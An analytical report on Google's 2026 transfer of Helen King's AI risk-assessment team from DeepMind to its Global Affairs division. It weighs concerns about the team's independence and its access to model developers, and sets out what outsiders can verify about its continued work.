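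The concern about independence comes from a conflict of interest. A risk assessment is useful only if the assessors can report bad news. Global Affairs represents Google to legislators and regulators, and bad news about a Google model makes that job harder. The division's head is likely to have some influence over what the team studies, whom it hires and what it publishes. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, researchers who know what their superiors would like to hear may start avoiding questions that could produce bad news.

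All of this is plausible, but the team hadn't yet moved, so it was a prediction. Neither Drecksler nor Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, another summary of the Journal's report, mentions any case of Global Affairs changing or blocking the team's work.

Google had put AI reviewers in Global Affairs before. In 2022 it moved RESIN, a team that advised on whether projects met the company's AI Principles, into the division's compliance unit. Google presented this as more centralised governance, while some members feared that it would bias their work, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Most teams didn't have to ask for RESIN's advice, but RESIN had enough influence to stop the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. It isn't clear whether it stopped those releases before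 or after the move, so its history doesn't settle whether fears about Global Affairs are justified.

King's team would not have been independent in DeepMind either. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for both the Gemini models and the Gemini app, and a poor test result could delay a launch he badly needs. Global Affairs is less directly exposed to that pressure, and if it still has a compliance unit, it also employs people with good reason to catch problems early. The move therefore exchanges one conflict of interest for another, and it is hard to say which is worse. The answer may depend on the work. The conflict may well be worse under the head of Gemini for weapons testing, but worse in the policy division for research on chatbots and mental health, where the findings could encourage new laws.

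The concern about access is harder to answer. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that team members feared they would see less of the developers' work and so might fail to ask the right research questions. Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and new dangers tend to come with new abilities, which the developers know about first. If the developers plan to let a chatbot remember years of conversations with each user, for example, anyone who wants to study how this affects people should hear about it months before the launch.

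Google could solve much of this without moving anyone back by giving people in Global Affairs the same permissions and inviting them to the same meetings. Casual conversations with developers would be harder to replace. Some distance also has advantages, and the laboratory already keeps its final tests from its developers. Ideally, the testers would see what the developers are doing without showing them the tests.

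Some members of the team asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and the company turned them down. The summaries don't give a number. Google may have refused because the team would need its specialists to do its job in any division. Still, the requests show that some members were worried enough to want a different job.

### Google's reply and the move of 2024

Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

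This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The same model can end up in a search engine, a chatbot and an office program, and a more unified group might notice a problem that occurs in all three. King was already working across divisions. In February 2026, she and Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, introduced the company's annual report on responsible AI. But a team can "inform" a decision without having much power over it, and the statement doesn't say which teams King's would be closer to or address independence or access to Gemini's developers.

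Two years earlier, Google had made nearly the opposite argument. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the company's model-building teams would be brought together in Google DeepMind, and that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would also move there "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the Responsible AI move and related changes would make it clearer who was accountable and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

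Google DeepMind still builds the models, so Pichai's reason for the 2024 move still applies. The staff who objected in 2026 made a very similar point about access.

The 2026 transfer didn't exactly reverse the 2024 move. By 2024, Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in AI testing, so even then it wasn't keeping all of this work next to the developers. It is also unknown how many of the people who joined DeepMind in 2024 were in King's team two years later. Google may have had good reasons to change its mind, but its statement about the 2026 transfer doesn't include one for moving the team away from where the models are built.

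### What outsiders can check

To continue its work in full after the move, the team has to keep its remit, its access to models and developers, enough computing power, its staff, and its freedom to publish. Outsiders can check some of these much better than others.

Publication is the easiest to track because research papers carry names and dates. A sharp fall in the team's output on the psychological effects of chatbots, for example, would be a warning sign, but a slow one. Papers take months to write and review, so most of those that appear in late 2026 will describe work done before the transfer. Outsiders also can't count the papers that a manager discouraged someone from writing.

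Google's safety reports on new models are a quicker way to see what the team's remit covers. The report on Gemini 4 Argon came out about six weeks after the planned date of the move and still covered weapons and manipulation. Google was evidently still testing for these risks, though much of the work on that model may have taken place before the team changed divisions. Later reports will be more informative, especially if outside testers find dangers that Google's own tests missed.

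Job advertisements and professional profiles can give a rough idea of staffing, but computing power and access are internal matters. Cai reports tensions between DeepMind and the cloud division over who gets Google's scarce AI chips. A risk team in a third division might have to wait for its share without anyone outside the company knowing.

Those people may hesitate to speak up. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes a dispute over non-disparagement agreements, which forbid employees to criticise the company. Many staff at DeepMind's London laboratory signed one as a condition of employment. It is unclear whether Google would, or legally could, enforce the agreements. Wilkins doesn't mention King's team, but if its members signed the same terms, they would take a risk by telling the public that they had lost access to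 a model.

### King's post since September

Reports of the transfer appeared in late August, when it was still a plan. A search found no report from September to December that Google had completed, delayed or dropped it. Google very probably went ahead, since it had announced the move to staff, refused to make exceptions for people who wanted to stay, and defended the decision to the Journal.

King appears to have kept her title and remained co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, but the only evidence is the November copy of Google DeepMind's page, which may be outdated.

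If King still co-chairs the council, an executive from Global Affairs now helps lead the review of DeepMind's projects. This would partly address the concern about access, because the council reviews models while they are still in development. It would also give the policy division a say in those reviews.

No public source names King's manager. Google's *Featured authors* list, saved on 5 September, identifies Kent Walker as president of Global Affairs, so she presumably reports to him, directly or indirectly.

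Tom Lue, DeepMind's former general counsel, might stand between them. He worked with King on the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework. By May 2026 he was the laboratory's vice president of "Frontier AI Global Affairs", according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, and oversaw its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. DeepMind had therefore put some of its safety work and its public policy under the same executive months before the transfer. No source says whether King's team was already part of Lue's organisation. If it was, the move changed the team's independence less than the objections suggest.

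It is also unclear whether Global Affairs has added to her team's tasks or removed any. No later source covers this, so the tasks described in August remain the best guide to what the team does.
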